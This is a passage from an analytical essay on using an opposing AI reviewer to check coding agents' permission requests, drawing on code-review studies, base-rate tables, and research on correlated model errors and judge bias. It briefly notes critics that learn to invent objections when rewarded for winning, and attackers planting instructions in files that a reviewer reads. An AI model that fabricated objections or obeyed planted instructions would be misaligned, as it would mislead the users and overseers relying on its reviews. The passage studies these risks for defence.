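A model that has to object to every request will often have no important objection, so it will raise weak ones, and users will learn to skip them. There is some evidence for each step. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models are too ready to criticise correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make them report errors that don't exist. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, 93% of the 15,652 AI comments that developers left unresolved never received a reply.

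Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed. In 60% of them, no more than 30% of the comments raised an important problem. The researchers probably undercounted such comments, because they searched for keywords about matters such as crashes and security, which a useful comment may not contain. They also can't show that poor comments caused anyone to abandon the work.

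The obvious fix is to let the opponent stay silent, as the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree with a solution. A developer should also reward the opponent for objections that turn out to be right, not for every refusal it wins, because critics rewarded for winning have learned to make things up. An over-sensitive critic is less of a problem during training, when no person has to read its false alarms.

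Silence solves the problem only if the opponent is accurate, and permission requests demand much more accuracy than code review does. Bugs are common in new code, but most requests are fine. Suppose an opponent objects to 80% of bad requests and 5% of acceptable ones:

| Bad requests per 1,000 | Justified objections | Unjustified objections | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 35 | 87% |
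| 30 | 24 | about 49 | 33% |
| 3 | about 2 | about 50 | 5% |

The same opponent is very reliable in the first row and nearly useless in the last. When only 3 requests in 1,000 are bad, at least half of its objections will be correct only if it objects to no more than about 0.24% of the acceptable requests. A company therefore can't assume that a good code reviewer will be a good opponent for permission requests. It can increase the share of correct objections by using the opponent only for risky kinds of action, where bad requests are more common.

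### An opponent with the agent's blind spots

If the same model writes the request and the objection, it may miss the same danger twice. This arrangement is already common in code review. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 94% of AI agents' reviews of agent-written code were reviews of their own work.

A reviewer model from another company may still make the same mistakes as the agent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points to this agreement, and about seven on a second leaderboard. When both models were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often,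 even if they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure. They also found that models acting as judges favour models that make similar mistakes. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. Yet when both answered the questions in multiple-choice form, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. An automatic reviewer might favour an agent that resembles it, even after reading a good objection.

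These results don't show how often an opponent would miss an agent's mistake. Two models that misread "clean up old branches" in the same way might still behave differently if one has to do the job and the other has to think of what could go wrong. OpenAI's code reviewer and the Codex agent are the same underlying model, yet authors acted on 46% of its comments on Codex's code, not much less than the 53% for code written by people. In a separate test with known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. Both gaps could arise because the reviewer tends to miss the same mistakes as Codex, or because people and Codex make different kinds of mistakes.

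A weaker model might make a more independent opponent, since its errors overlap less with those of the best models. Finding a fault can also be easier than doing the task. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95% of its verdicts on answers. The stronger model's verdicts were treated as correct, so any mistakes the two models shared would have counted as successes. A weak opponent also helps only if it recognises bad requests better than the approver does.

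The safest way to test an opposing reviewer is to collect bad requests that the agent has actually made and count how many the reviewer objects to. Giving the reviewer facts from ordinary software also helps. For example, the output of a program that lists who last changed each branch doesn't depend on the models' assumptions.

### An opponent that sees only the request

An opposing reviewer that reads only "delete all branches that match this pattern" can point out that deletion is risky, which the user already knows. In OpenAI's tests, when GPT-5 saw only the lines that a pull request would change, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

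The devil's advocate in Chiang and colleagues' experiment had a similar limitation. The AI model's predictions were especially poor for Black defendants with few earlier offences, because the researchers had removed such people from its training data. The advocate had the defendant's profile and the model's prediction, but no information about how the model had been trained, so it could ask whether the model was biased but couldn't tell the group when to distrust its predictions. The researchers suggest that information about the training might have made the advocate more useful.

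A reviewer assigned to argue against a coding agent's requests should therefore be able to read the repository and run searches, but not change anything. Reading and searching add cost and delay, and they expose the reviewer to instructions that an attacker has planted in a file. Since the reviewer can't approve or carry out the action, an attacker can usually do no worse than make it stay silent or raise a false objection. Its silence is dangerous mainly if the user has come to treat it as permission.

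Even with full access, an opponent won't find facts that nobody has written down. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and 64 of them concerned code that developers had written to suit needs the AI reviewer couldn't see. Similarly, if a team agreed over lunch to drop an old project, its branches will look as if they were abandoned by mistake. In such cases, the opponent should ask a question rather than present a guess as a danger.

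### An objection to the branch deletion

The two models in the debate over the 14 branches needed several turns to reach the file that exists only on Priya's branch. If the user has already confirmed that the agent may delete branches on the server, an opponent that has searched the repository could make the point in one short objection:

> Deleting the branch `priya-export` would destroy the server's only copy of `rates.csv`, and Priya may not have her own. I recommend deleting the other 13 branches now and asking Priya about this one.

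This takes about eleven seconds to read. It gives a fact missing from the request, the worst effect that the fact makes plausible, and a narrower action that still does most of what the user wanted. A model that had to object without looking at anything would probably write something vaguer:

| Part of the objection | Useful version | Useless version |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | One branch has a file that exists nowhere else on the server | Some branches may contain important work |
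| Worst plausible effect | Priya loses that file | The company could suffer serious data loss |
| Narrower alternative | Delete the other 13 branches | Proceed with caution |

Everything in the last column is true of almost any deletion, so it can't help the user tell this deletion from a safe one. The useful objection names a file that the user can search for. The software could also run that search and show the result beside the objection, which would protect the user if the reviewer had invented the file.

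Including the narrower alternative may do the most to get people to act on the objection. Cynthia and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a review comment's success was a code change that the developer could apply directly, and that developers were less likely to act on long comments. A permission prompt could offer the same convenience with a button that deletes only the 13 safe branches. Without such a button, the user must either ignore the objection or refuse the whole request.

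The opponent should leave out claims it can't support, such as that losing the file would delay Priya's project. If the server keeps deleted branches for a while, the worst plausible effect is a few minutes of work to restore one, so the software should display the server's retention setting even if neither model mentions it.

If the opponent finds nothing, it could report what it checked, for example that the contents of all 14 branches are already in the main version. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean code review as a guarantee, and users could come to treat "no objection" on a permission prompt the same way. A list of checks at least lets the user notice what is missing from it, such as asking Priya.
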